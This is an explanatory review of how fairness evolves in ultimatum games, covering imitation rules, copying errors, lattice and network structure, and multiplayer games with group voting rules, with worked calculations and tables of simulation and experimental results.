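# How network structure and repeated group interaction affect the evolution of fairness in multiplayer games

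## The ultimatum game and how strategies spread by imitation

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a resource and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Experimenters have used the game since 1982 to study fairness, because self-interest alone predicts a very unequal division and people seldom agree to one. Many real bargains involve more than two parties. An employer making a pay offer needs enough employees to vote for it, and those employees may meet again in other groups, such as when a department divides its bonus or a committee its budget. Researchers simulate such situations to study whether agents come to make fairer offers when a network makes them meet the same partners in several overlapping groups. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2017), in *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in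 social networks*, found that agents did so in the networks they simulated. They attributed the effect to structural power, which is roughly the share of one agent's groups that also include another agent. Their model builds on two older ideas, the two-player game and a rule by which agents copy one another.

### The two-player game

Let the resource be worth 1. The Proposer offers a fraction p to the Responder and keeps 1 − p if the Responder accepts. The Responder accepts if p is at least q, his or her acceptance threshold.

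To predict how self-interested players behave, game theorists reason backward from the last move. Suppose the players divide 10 euros in whole euros. A Responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of at least 1 euro, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A Proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than 1 euro. The predicted outcome is therefore the smallest positive offer, with the Responder's acceptance threshold no higher than that offer. Both approach zero as the resource is divided into smaller units.

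The game has many other equilibria if we only require, as John Nash did, that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2024) describe the whole range of them in *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game*. If a Responder refuses everything below 5 euros, the Proposer's best offer is 5, and the Responder loses nothing by this rule because the Proposer never offers less. The backward argument also requires each player's plan to be the best one at moments that play never reaches. A Responder who was offered 4 euros would do better to accept. Only the equilibrium with the lowest offer meets this requirement, and it is called the subgame-perfect equilibrium. High thresholds can therefore persist as long as nobody makes an offer below them, which also matters for the dynamics of whole populations, discussed below.

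### What people do

In the first ultimatum game experiment, in 1982, Proposers gave away 36.7% of the money on average. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a rejection rate of 16.2%. Average offers varied widely between studies. For example, 21 participants in Peru offered 26% on average, while 11 participants in Japan offered 51%. Even between the smallest and largest stakes in the sample, measured against national income per head, the share offered fell by less than six percentage points.

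Krakovská and colleagues report that Responders in Western industrialised societies reject offers below 20% about half the time and almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. In a newer summary, *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) report a mean offer of 41.5% and a mean acceptance threshold of 27.1%. The most common offer is an even split, and fewer than 4% of offers are 10% of the resource or less. Schank and Miller regard the gap between the two averages as a puzzle in itself, since a slightly stingier Proposer should be able to exploit it.

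These figures come mostly from experiments in which each person plays one role, whereas simulated agents usually play both. Han and colleagues had people play both roles at once in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, and Responders' thresholds came close to the self-interested prediction. So an average offer that differs from 40% is not enough to show that a simulation of agents in both roles has failed.

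### Strategies that spread

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players reason about their choices. Each agent has a strategy, plays it, and receives a payoff, and strategies that earn more become more common. This process can model genetic inheritance or social learning. The payoff serves as the agent's "fitness", which in social learning means how readily others copy the agent.

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, write a strategy as a pair (p, q), where p is the share an agent offers as Proposer and q is the smallest share it accepts as Responder. When two agents meet and each plays both roles once, the first earns 1 − p₁ if p₁ is at least q₂, plus p₂ if p₂ is at least q₁. If the first agent plays (0.4, 0.4) and the second plays (0.3, 0.3), the second accepts the offer of 0.4, so the first earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.4. The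 first rejects the offer of 0.3, so neither earns anything more, and the agent that offers and demands more ends up with the higher payoff.

Whether the other agent now copies it depends on the imitation rule. Santos and colleagues use a form that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics. Agent A compares itself with agent B and adopts B's strategy with probability

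1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are the two payoffs and β is the strength of selection. In the example f_B − f_A is 0.2. With β = 10, the value in Santos and colleagues' simulations, the exponent is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and A copies B with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. Had B been the one to make the comparison, it would have copied the poorer agent with the remaining 12%. With β = 1 the first probability drops to 55%. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and A tosses a coin, while a very large β means that agents always copy the better-off and never the worse-off. Since Santos and colleagues add up an agent's payoffs over all its groups, the same β bites harder where agents play more games.

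A strategy that earns more in a single pairing can still earn less on average across a population. In a well-mixed population, where there is no network and anyone may meet anyone, agents with the strategy (0.3, 0.3) earn 1 from each meeting with their own kind, while a lone (0.4, 0.4) agent among them earns only 0.6 per meeting. The fairer strategy earns more on average once it makes up over 40% of a large population. More generally, when two strategies each have p equal to q, the more generous one, with p = q = x, earns more once its share of the population exceeds x.

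Fairness nevertheless decays, because the thresholds for accepting offers can fall by chance. Nowak and colleagues show this with three strategies, which in the numbers used here are fair (0.4, 0.4), stingy (0.3, 0.3) and soft (0.4, 0.3). The soft strategy offers as much as the fair one but accepts offers as low as the stingy one does. Among fair agents it earns exactly as much as the fair strategy, because nobody makes a low offer for it to accept, so chance can make it common. Stingy agents then get their offers accepted, keep 0.7 where the others keep 0.6, and spread until they are the whole population. With the full range of strategies, the simulations of Nowak and colleagues ended close to (0, 0). The outcome changed when Proposers could sometimes learn which offers a Responder had accepted before, because accepting a low offer then leads to more low offers.

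Later models without a network produce similarly low offers. In the fully connected populations of *More Than Opinions* (Krakovská and Hanel, 2025), offers settled between 3% and 9%. Schank and Miller, whose agents could choose only multiples of 0.1, found mean offers of about 0.2 when strategies started out random and about 0.1 when all agents started at zero.

In this literature, one population is fairer than another if its average evolved offer is closer to an equal split and its average evolved threshold is higher. An agent with a high q rejects low offers because that is its strategy, which it keeps until it copies another. The models don't include any concern for equality or resentment of low offers.

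### Errors, exploration and noise

Imitation can spread strategies but cannot create them, so modellers add two sources of new ones. The first is copying error. In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, when an agent copies another's p and q, each value shifts by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction. The second is random exploration, or mutation in biological terms. With a probability of one in a thousand, for a population of a thousand, the agent picks a random p and q instead of copying. Santos and colleagues note that more of either tends to raise offers.

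Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, showed that noise can produce fair offers without any network. They simulated 100 agents, each of whom played all the others in both roles. At every step, one random agent copied another's strategy, with high earners more likely to be copied, or occasionally adopted a random strategy. Under strong selection, offers and thresholds fell towards zero. Under very weak selection, both averaged about 0.5, the middle of the scale. Between these extremes, many settings produced offers of 0.3 to 0.5 and thresholds of 0.2 to 0.35, roughly matching human behaviour.

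Their explanation depends on how often new strategies appear. If they appear rarely, each one either dies out or takes over before the next arrives, so its success depends on out-earning a single random rival. Suppose an agent with p = q = x faces a rival with p = q = y, where y is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Against a less generous rival, the agent leads by 1 − 2x, as in the example of 0.4 against 0.3. Against a more generous one, only the rival's offers are accepted, and the agent's lead is 2y − 1, which is negative for y below one half. The average lead over all rivals is 2x − 3x², which is largest at x = 1/3. Rand and colleagues get the same answer when p and q can differ.

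If exploration is very frequent, every strategy is present at once and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An offer of p is then accepted with probability p and leaves the Proposer 1 − p, so the Proposer's expected payoff is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. A positive threshold only loses the Responder money, so the best strategy is (1/2, 0), which offers half and accepts any offer. At intermediate exploration rates, the most common strategy has a positive threshold and offers more than that threshold.

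Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that much of this is an artefact of drawing newcomers' strategies at random. Random newcomers have an average offer and threshold of 1/2, regardless of the population's current values. Once selection has lowered those values to 0.1, nearly all new ones are higher. When they reran the simulations with newcomers that differed from their parents by at most 0.1, the average offer and threshold both fell. Weaker selection raised them again, but matching observed offers this way is weak evidence for the model. Without selection both averages are 1/2, so some strength of selection will produce any offer between zero and 1/2. Models of this kind also predict that thresholds of zero are the most common and that higher ones become steadily rarer, a pattern that laboratory data do not show.

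I find one part of the noise argument untouched by this.

Mistakes in this game can be much more expensive for Proposers than for Responders. A Responder who rejects 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, but a Proposer who offers 1 euro when 2 would have been accepted loses 8. Proposers therefore do well to offer somewhat more than seems necessary, as long as some Responders in the population still reject low offers. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, added the noise to the decisions themselves, so that an agent's actual offer and threshold varied at random around its inherited values. Offers rose as the noise grew, but thresholds did not.

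A high average offer on a network is little evidence by itself that the network promotes fairness. It needs to be compared with the average offer in a well-mixed population under the same selection strength and the same errors, as Santos and colleagues do. The result can also depend on the selection strength. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) modelled Proposers and Responders as separate populations and found no significant difference between local and global interaction when selection was weak. Local interaction favoured fairer strategies only as selection grew stronger.

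### Networks in outline

A network consists of nodes, here the agents, and links between them. Suppose a network has five agents, where A is linked to B, C and D, B is also linked to C, and D is also linked to E. The degree of a node is its number of links, so A has degree 3 and E has degree 1. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. A's neighbours form three pairs, B–C, B–D and C–D, and only B and C are linked, so A's coefficient is 1/3. B's coefficient is 1 because its only two neighbours, A and C, are linked. Path length is the smallest number of links needed to get from one node to another, which is one from A to B and three from B to E. The average path length over all ten pairs in this network is 1.7.

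The simulations repeatedly use two kinds of network. In a regular ring, agents are arranged in a circle and each is linked to its k nearest neighbours. With k = 6, each agent has three neighbours on either side, many of which are linked to each other, and the most distant agents in a ring of 1,000 are 167 links apart. In a homogeneous random network, every agent also has the same number of links, but the links are placed at random, so there is hardly any such clustering and paths are short. In the model of Santos and colleagues, agents copy only their direct neighbours, so the number of imitations needed for a strategy to spread from one agent to another is at least the number of links on the shortest path between them.

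## Two-player ultimatum games on lattices and networks

In a well-mixed population, a few fair agents among many stingy ones earn too little to spread. On a network, they can spread even if agents still play in pairs. In *The spatial ultimatum game*, Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000) found that selection led to very low offers without spatial structure and to much fairer ones with it.

They placed agents on a ring and on a square lattice, a grid on which each agent has neighbours above, below, left and right. *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game* (Wedgwood, 2010), a thesis that Page supervised, describes the model and repeats the simulations. In each generation, every agent plays each neighbour in both roles and adds up its payoffs. Each position then receives a new strategy, copied with a small random error from either the agent already there or one of its neighbours. The probability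 that an agent is copied is proportional to its payoff. In the well-mixed version, agents play with the whole population, and each new strategy can come from any agent.

### Why the edge of a cluster moves

Suppose a long row of agents with the fair strategy (0.4, 0.4) from the previous section borders a long row with the stingy strategy (0.3, 0.3) on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. An agent between two of its own kind earns 1 from each, for a total of 2. The fair agent at the border earns 1 from its fair neighbour and, as before, 0.6 from its stingy one, for a total of 1.6. The stingy agent at the border earns 1 from its stingy neighbour and 0.4 from its fair one, for a total of 1.4.

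Three agents compete for the first stingy agent's position, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs: its fair neighbor (1.6), the agent itself (1.4), and its stingy neighbor (2). The position therefore turns fair with probability 1.6/5, or 32%. Likewise, the last fair agent's position turns stingy with probability 1.4/5, or 28%, so the fair cluster tends to grow. If fair agents offer p, the two probabilities are (2 − p)/5 and (1 + p)/5, and the cluster tends to grow whenever p is below one half. The size of the stingy offer does not matter as long as fair agents reject it.

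On a ring, an agent at the edge of a cluster is the same type as half of its partners, however rare that type is elsewhere. Fair agents therefore do not need to make up as large a share of the population as they do in a well-mixed one.

Small clusters of fair agents are at a disadvantage. Two fair agents alone among stingy ones tend to multiply only if they offer 0.43 or less. For a three-by-three block on a square lattice, Wedgwood gives a limit of 0.342. An agent just outside such a block has one fair neighbour and three stingy ones, so most candidates for its position are stingy.

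Clusters also limit the damage when acceptance thresholds fall by chance, as can happen when the soft strategy (0.4, 0.3) spreads inside a fair cluster. At a border between soft and stingy agents, the soft agent earns 1.9 and the stingy one 2.1, so stingy agents advance. But fair agents elsewhere on the ring can win that ground back, because they gain ground at their own border with stingy agents. A few surviving fair agents could not do this in a well-mixed population.

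How far the edge moves depends on how agents copy. Under the imitation rule that Santos and colleagues use, with β = 10, each agent compares itself with one random neighbour. The payoff difference across the edge is again 0.2, so when the two agents at the edge compare themselves with each other, the one with the lower payoff copies with probability 88% and the other with probability 12%, as before. Each picks the other half the time, so the chances of a change are 44% and 6%, a much larger difference than between 32% and 28%. If agents always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, the edge does not move, because each agent at the edge has a neighbour of its own kind with a payoff of 2.

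### The number and arrangement of neighbours

Wedgwood ran the game on several networks of 100 agents each, starting from random strategies, and averaged the results over generations 10,000 to 100,000. In the random networks, every agent had the same number of links.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Mean offer | Mean acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, small copying errors | 99 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.05–0.07 |
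| Ring | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Random | 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random | 8 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On a lattice of 10,000 agents, offers first fell from their random starting values, then rose to a mean of 0.33 once clusters had formed, so the final level is not simply left over from the start. The ring figures for four and eight neighbours may be too low. Wedgwood suspects that offers in those populations were still rising, since the original results suggest about 0.39 and 0.28.

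The size of the copying errors also matters. When errors could reach 0.05 in either direction, as in the simulations of Santos and colleagues, even Wedgwood's well-mixed population offered 0.27 on average. But its mean threshold was only 0.10, while thresholds on the ring and lattice stayed close to offers.

Unlike agents in a well-mixed population, agents on a ring or lattice have few neighbours, and those neighbours are close to one another. Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, studied these two features separately, using networks of 1,000 to 10,000 agents and the same payoff-proportional copying. Starting from a ring, they repeatedly took two links and swapped the partners, which makes the network more random while every agent keeps its degree. This rewiring steadily lowered offers, which varied almost linearly with the clustering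 coefficient. Offers were also lower when agents had more neighbours, especially on random networks. With very few neighbours, however, even agents on random networks offered well above the self-interested prediction.

To explain this, they calculated how many fair agents to expect one generation after a pair of them appears among stingy agents. When each agent has four neighbours, the expected number grows at offers up to about 0.29 on a ring, but only up to about 0.15 on a random network. The pair has the same number of links and earns the same in both. On the ring, however, some stingy agents are neighbours of both fair agents. These stingy agents have two fair agents to copy, and they earn less because both reject their offers. On the random network, the pair's six other links lead to six different agents, each with only one fair neighbour.

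The clustering coefficient cannot be the whole explanation. It is zero on a square lattice, where no two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other, and nearly zero on a large random network. Yet in Wedgwood's simulations, offers were 0.24 on the lattice and only 0.10 on the random network with the same degree. The lattice does have many loops of four links. For example, an agent's upper and right-hand neighbours are both linked to the agent diagonally up and to the right. Such loops let a cluster stay compact, but the clustering coefficient misses them because it counts only triangles.

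### Other update rules, and thresholds close to offers

In *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011) tested whether the lattice result depends on how agents copy. Most of their simulations used a square lattice of 40 by 40 agents with random starting strategies. Under one rule, agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff if it was higher than their own. Under the other, proportional imitation, an agent picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had a higher payoff, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. They also varied whether partners played each role exactly once or drew roles at random, and whether copies contained errors of up to 0.001.

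Under proportional imitation, mean offers were between 0.38 and 0.41 in all four variants, and mean thresholds were between 0.36 and 0.38. When players copied their best neighbour, offers were 0.34 to 0.35 with random roles. Under the same rule with fixed roles and no errors, several strategies coexisted in frozen clusters, as the example of the motionless edge suggests, and the mean offer was 0.18. With fixed roles and small errors, offers fell to 0.015.

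In most variants, agents typically ended up offering only about 0.02 more than the minimum they would accept. Iranzo and colleagues explain this in two steps. Strategies near (0, 0) disappear early, because once offers and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, an agent with (0, 0) earns 1/4 on average from playing a partner in both roles, while the average agent earns 1/2. After that, success depends on earning more than one's neighbours. If an agent had to beat only a single random neighbour, the best strategy would be (1/2, 1/2). But an agent also needs to do well with its other neighbours, and if we exclude strategies that typically complete only one of the two deals, the best strategy becomes (1/4, 1/4). The simulated offers lie between 1/4 and 1/2.

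The one variant in which offers collapsed suggests why they stay high elsewhere. When offers and thresholds nearly coincide, small copying errors cause many rejections between almost identical agents, so an agent with a slightly lower threshold completes more deals and earns more. If everyone reliably copies the best-paid neighbour, thresholds can gradually fall, and offers follow. Iranzo and colleagues argue that random roles or a random choice of whom to copy disrupt this process, so fair offers survive because evolution stalls. That is a weaker claim than saying the lattice favours fair offers, and their runs lasted at most 40,000 generations. The recovery of offers in Wedgwood's simulations is evidence that evolution does push offers up, at least under payoff-proportional copying. Kuperman and Risau Gusman also let the population settle for a million generations and averaged over a million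 more, and offers on their clustered networks remained high.

Thresholds this close to offers do not match human behaviour. In the summary by Schank and Miller, people's average offer exceeds their average threshold by about 14 percentage points. Results on lattices of 10 by 10 agents were closer to this, with offers averaging 0.31 to 0.32 and thresholds 0.22 under proportional imitation without random roles. Iranzo and colleagues suggest that human behaviour may have evolved in small groups, but the small lattices may equally have lacked some of the strategies that win on larger ones. When the researchers added a few agents with p and q near 1/4 to the starting population, the gap between offers and thresholds closed again.

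Some models force every agent to have p equal to q. Offers then approach one half even in a well-mixed population, so a high offer in such a model is not evidence of a network effect. Offers can also rise when agents learn from their own payoffs by Q-learning instead of imitating others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that Q-learning agents on a lattice become fairer than imitators.

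### How finely offers can vary

The models so far let agents choose any number between 0 and 1, but people bargaining over 10 euros usually think in whole euros. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, divided the ranges of offers and thresholds into equal intervals and let agents copy the interval rather than the exact value. They used square lattices with sides of 200 to 1,600 agents and the same imitation rule as Santos and colleagues, at a strength equivalent to β = 10.

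With three or five intervals, the two least generous strategies took over and coexisted. With five, all surviving agents had thresholds below 0.2, but some offered less than 0.2 and others between 0.2 and 0.4. With more intervals, a single strategy took over, and its offer was fairer when the division was finer. In most runs, this offer was around 0.32 with 11 intervals, 0.40 with 21, 0.45 with 41 and 0.48 with 161. The threshold was usually one interval below the offer. Rewiring a tenth of the links at random did not change this pattern.

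The winner was often not the most common strategy early on, and it spread only after several more common ones had eliminated one another. The simulations show that how finely the choices are divided matters on a lattice, but they do not isolate the reason. Comparing models with different step sizes is therefore risky. Schank and Miller's agents, who could choose only multiples of 0.1, had about as many options as those in the version with 11 intervals.

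A companion paper, *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012), covers a model with five strategies, each with an offer p equal to its acceptance threshold q. The middle strategy, with both values around one half, won. Adding a sixth strategy with a fixed offer and a lower threshold could stop the fair strategy from winning, even where the newcomer did not beat it directly, because the newcomer helped less generous strategies survive. For instance, a newcomer with p = 0.4 and q = 0 coexisted with the two least generous of the original strategies, and the fair one disappeared. Newcomers that demanded more than they offered, or offered more than 0.82, died out. Requiring offers and thresholds to be equal therefore excludes the strategies that most threaten fairness.

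### Random networks, hubs and communities

Everyone on a lattice or ring has the same number of neighbours, while in social networks some people have far more contacts than others. *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo et al., 2008) compared random networks, in which degrees vary moderately, with scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links. Both had 10,000 agents with four links on average. When agents used proportional imitation and their offers and acceptance thresholds were independent, the most common offers were around 0.3 on both networks. Nearly all offers on random networks were close to that value, but those on scale-free networks ranged from 0 to 1 across runs.

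Hubs explain the wider range. Suppose a hub has 40 neighbours in a population where p and q are both 0.5, and the hub offers and demands 0.8. All neighbours accept its offers and it rejects all of theirs, so it earns 40 × 0.2 = 8. A neighbour with four other links earns 4 from those and 0.8 from the hub. The hub gives away most of each resource but still earns more, so its neighbours copy it. A stingy hub can succeed in the same way. Hubs spread whichever strategy they have, so the outcome is less predictable but not necessarily fairer.

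The offer of 0.3 that Sinatra and colleagues found on a random network is three times what Wedgwood found with the same average degree. A likely reason is that new strategies could appear only in Wedgwood's model. Sinatra and colleagues had agents copy exactly, so evolution could only select among the strategies present at the start. In Wedgwood's model, copying errors kept introducing slightly lower thresholds, and the random network had few compact clusters to limit their spread.

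Sinatra and colleagues also tried agents with p = 1 − q, who want the same amount in either role. These agents' offers peaked near one half on both kinds of network, as they would in a well-mixed population. Changing the update rule to "social penalty" had a larger effect. Under this rule, the poorest agent in the population and all its neighbours receive random new strategies, so an agent that exploits its neighbours risks being replaced along with them. On scale-free networks, offers peaked around 0.4 and thresholds around 0.6. Agents with many links offered about half and accepted as little as about 0.2, whereas those with few links offered less and demanded more. On random networks, the most common agents offered under 0.25 and demanded over 0.75, so no two of them could make a deal.

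Mosleh and Heydari (2017), in *Fair Topologies*, looked for the network features that best predict offers. They simulated 26 networks of 100 to 125 agents, including rings, lattices, trees, random networks and scale-free networks, with 1,024 random starts for each. An agent's score was its average payoff per neighbour, and agents copied only higher-scoring neighbours. Offers were lower on networks with a higher average degree. They were higher on networks with more hubs and on networks with stronger communities. Mosleh and Heydari measured the strength of communities by modularity, which is how many more links fall inside communities than one would expect if agents with the same degrees linked at random. Fully connected and random networks had the lowest offers and trees the highest. Trees contain no triangles, so their clustering coefficient is zero, which is further evidence that the coefficient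 doesn't capture every feature of a network that affects offers.

The effect of communities was more robust than that of hubs. When starting offers and thresholds ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the hub effect disappeared, but offers still rose with modularity. When agents compared total payoffs instead of averages, the hub effect grew stronger, because hubs play many games and their strategies were then more likely to be copied. Two features of the model limit its conclusions. With β = 0.1 and payoffs averaged per neighbour, agents copied a higher-scoring neighbour about half the time, almost regardless of how much more it earned. The simulations also stopped once strategies had settled, and agents ignored differences in strategy below 0.05, so any slow decline in thresholds would have gone undetected.

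The model of Krakovská and Hanel, in which agents age, reproduce and die, supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Their structured populations began as a ring of 250 agents with eight links each, and every newborn was linked to its parents and six others. When both partners were equally likely to propose and agents could reproduce from birth, offers stayed at about 5% to 15% if at least one of the six was a random member of the population. Offers were noticeably higher if all six were neighbours of the parents. Linking newborns only to their parents and their parents' neighbours also raised the clustering coefficient and split the population into 4 to 17 separate communities. But when Krakovská and Hanel ran a conventional model of fixed size on one of the resulting networks, offers were significantly lower than in the full model, so births and deaths must account for part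 of the effect.

### What pairwise play leaves out

In all these models, agents play only in pairs and never as a group, a limitation that Krakovská and Hanel mention in their own model. A's earnings from a game with B depend only on their two strategies. A third agent, C, can influence A and B by being copied or by changing what they earn in other games, but C doesn't help decide their deal or receive a share of it.

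In the earlier example, an employer needs enough employees to vote for a pay offer. If B accepts and C refuses, B may get nothing because C demanded more. If the offer passes without C's vote, C still receives a share and loses nothing by having demanded more. In the pairwise models, common neighbours don't affect how often two linked agents play each other, but in group games each common neighbour can bring them together again in another group, where each may have a vote on what the other receives.

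## Offers made to a group: the multiplayer ultimatum game without a network

*Evolutionary dynamics of group fairness* (Santos et al., 2015) extended the ultimatum game to any number of players. One Proposer offers a fraction p of the resource to N − 1 Responders, who vote on the offer. If enough of them accept, the Proposer keeps 1 − p and all the Responders share p equally, including those who voted against the offer. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

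### The vote and the payoffs

As in the two-player game, a Responder accepts if the offer p is at least their threshold q. The group acceptance rule M is the smallest fraction of Responders who must accept for the offer to pass. Suppose a group has seven members, M is 0.5 and the Proposer offers 0.6. Three of the six Responders must accept. If their thresholds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, three do, so the Proposer keeps 0.4 and each Responder receives 0.6/6, or 0.1. If M were 0.6, the offer would need four votes and would fail.

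M is a fraction here, as in the 2017 model of Santos and colleagues. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) instead uses M for a number of Responders. M = 1 therefore means that every Responder must accept in the 2017 model, but that one acceptance is enough in the 2019 model.

Everyone receives the same share when 1 − p = p/(N − 1), which gives p = 1 − 1/N. The fair offer is therefore 1/2 with one Responder, 4/5 with four, 6/7 (about 0.86) with six and 9/10 with nine. In a group of seven, an offer of 1/2 leaves the Proposer with six times as much as each Responder. These figures assume that Responders share the offer equally, but Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2017), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, let the Proposer offer two Responders different amounts.

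In the 2017 model, each member of a group proposes once and responds N − 1 times. Agent i therefore earns

(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) Σ pₖaₖ,

where the sum runs over the other members k, and a is 1 if the group accepts that member's offer and 0 if it doesn't. If all members make the same offer p and the group accepts it, each earns 1 − p as Proposer and (N − 1) × p/(N − 1) = p as a Responder. The total is 1, whatever p is. Seven agents who all offer 0.05 end the round with the same payoffs as seven who all offer 6/7.

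A high average offer therefore describes the agents' strategies and does not necessarily mean that they end up more equal. The offer determines how unequal the shares are within a single game, and this inequality lasts if some agents propose more often than others. Higher offers also do not make a group richer, because an accepted offer only changes how the resource is divided, and value is lost only when an offer is rejected.

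Santos and colleagues point out that an agent earns most when it offers as little as possible and everyone else offers a lot. If an agent in a group of seven lowers its offer by 0.1 and the offer is still accepted, the agent gains 0.1 and each of the other six loses about 0.017.

### Why theory predicts low offers

A Responder's vote changes the outcome only when the offer needs exactly one more acceptance to pass, and then accepting any positive offer earns the Responder more than rejecting it. A Proposer who foresees this will offer almost nothing. Santos and colleagues conclude that the subgame-perfect equilibrium has the lowest possible offer and threshold for every group size and acceptance rule.

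If an offer needs two or more votes to pass, this conclusion also needs the assumption that Responders vote as if their own vote were decisive. Without it, a plan in which everyone rejects offers below 0.8 is also subgame-perfect, because when all Responders reject an offer, none of them can get it accepted by switching alone. The Proposer's best reply to that plan is to offer 0.8.

Something similar holds for agents that imitate. Refusing a low offer lowers a Responder's payoff only if that one vote changes whether the offer passes, so selection against high acceptance thresholds can be weaker than in the two-player game.

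### Two ways to compare an offer with a threshold

Teixeira, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, use the same payoffs, but their formula compares the threshold q with one Responder's share, p/(N − 1), instead of the whole offer. In a group of seven, a Responder with a threshold of 0.3 would accept an offer of 0.6 under the 2017 and 2019 definitions but reject it under the 2021 formula, because each share is only 0.1. This Responder would reject even an offer of p = 1, which gives each of the six Responders only 0.17.

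Teixeira and colleagues describe q as the least an agent will accept, relative to the most a Responder could earn in a group of that size. That maximum is 1/(N − 1), so a share of p/(N − 1) is the fraction p of it. Their description therefore fits the older comparison of q with p better than it fits their own formula. They mention comparing q with the whole offer as an alternative, which would suit agents that ignore group size or care about what the group as a whole receives. Offers mean the same thing in all these papers, but the meaning of a threshold of 0.1 may differ between them.

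### Stricter rules, larger groups and errors

In their 2015 simulations, Santos and colleagues found that offers rose significantly when more Responders had to accept. In the 2017 paper's well-mixed populations, with groups of seven, offers also rose with the number of required acceptances, but thresholds did not.

Proposers respond to the rule because it changes which offer earns them the most. Suppose, for example, thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they are when agents explore very often. Each Responder then accepts an offer of p with probability p. If all must accept, the Proposer's expected payoff is (1 − p)pᴺ⁻¹, which is highest at p = 1 − 1/N. If one acceptance is enough, the expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹), which is highest at a much lower offer.

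| Group size | Most profitable offer if one Responder must accept | Most profitable offer if all must accept | Fair split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When every Responder must accept, the most profitable offer for a Proposer who cares only about money is the fair split. With six Responders, the fair split is an offer of 6/7, and if their thresholds are random, all six accept it only 40% of the time.

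The effect of group size depends on how many acceptances an offer needs. In a larger group, a Proposer who needs only one acceptance can find it more easily and offer less, while a Proposer who needs everyone to accept has more people to satisfy. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games*, give this explanation for the same pattern among agents that learn from their own payoffs.

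The acceptance rule matters only if thresholds vary. If every Responder would accept an offer of 0.1, every group would too, whatever M is. Errors keep thresholds varied, which may be one reason offers in the 2015 simulations became even fairer when agents made mistakes in copying strategies or judging others' earnings. Misjudging payoffs works much like weak selection, because it makes agents copy those who earn less more often. In *Moderate Responder Committees Maximize Fairness in (N×M)-Person Ultimatum Games*, Bloembergen and Santos cite the 2015 paper for the expectation that stronger selection makes offers less fair.

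As in the two-player game, random new strategies raise low average offers towards one half. In a group of seven, however, one half is still far below the fair split, so random strategies could explain offers higher than theory predicts, but not an equal division.

### How people play in groups of five and ten

In a 2019 study, Santos and colleagues tested whether people respond to the acceptance rule, using 400 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups had five or ten members, and either one Responder or all of them had to accept the offer. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. Everyone first had to pass a test of the rules. Knowing the group size and the acceptance rule, they then stated what they would offer as Proposer and the lowest offer they would accept as Responder. The researchers later combined these answers in random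 groups to calculate earnings. Participants received 0.40 dollars plus a bonus of up to 0.60 dollars that depended on the result.

| Group size | Responders who must accept | Mean offer | Mean acceptance threshold | Fair split | Proposer's share relative to one Responder's, at the mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.279 | 0.179 | 0.80 | 10 times |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.328 | 0.218 | 0.80 | 8 times |
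| 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.265 | 0.202 | 0.90 | 25 times |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 0.354 | 0.234 | 0.90 | 16 times |

The stricter rule significantly raised offers in both group sizes. It also raised thresholds, but the increase was statistically significant only in groups of five. The increase in groups of ten was nearly as large, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the effect on thresholds depends on group size. Larger groups received lower offers when one acceptance was enough and higher offers when all had to accept, as in the calculation above, though the effect was much weaker.

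Even when all nine Responders had to accept, offers were less than half the fair split. On average, participants also offered the nine Responders less in total than the 40% or so that Proposers in other experiments usually offer a single Responder. The comparison is loose, because these participants stated a strategy for both roles and played for small amounts.

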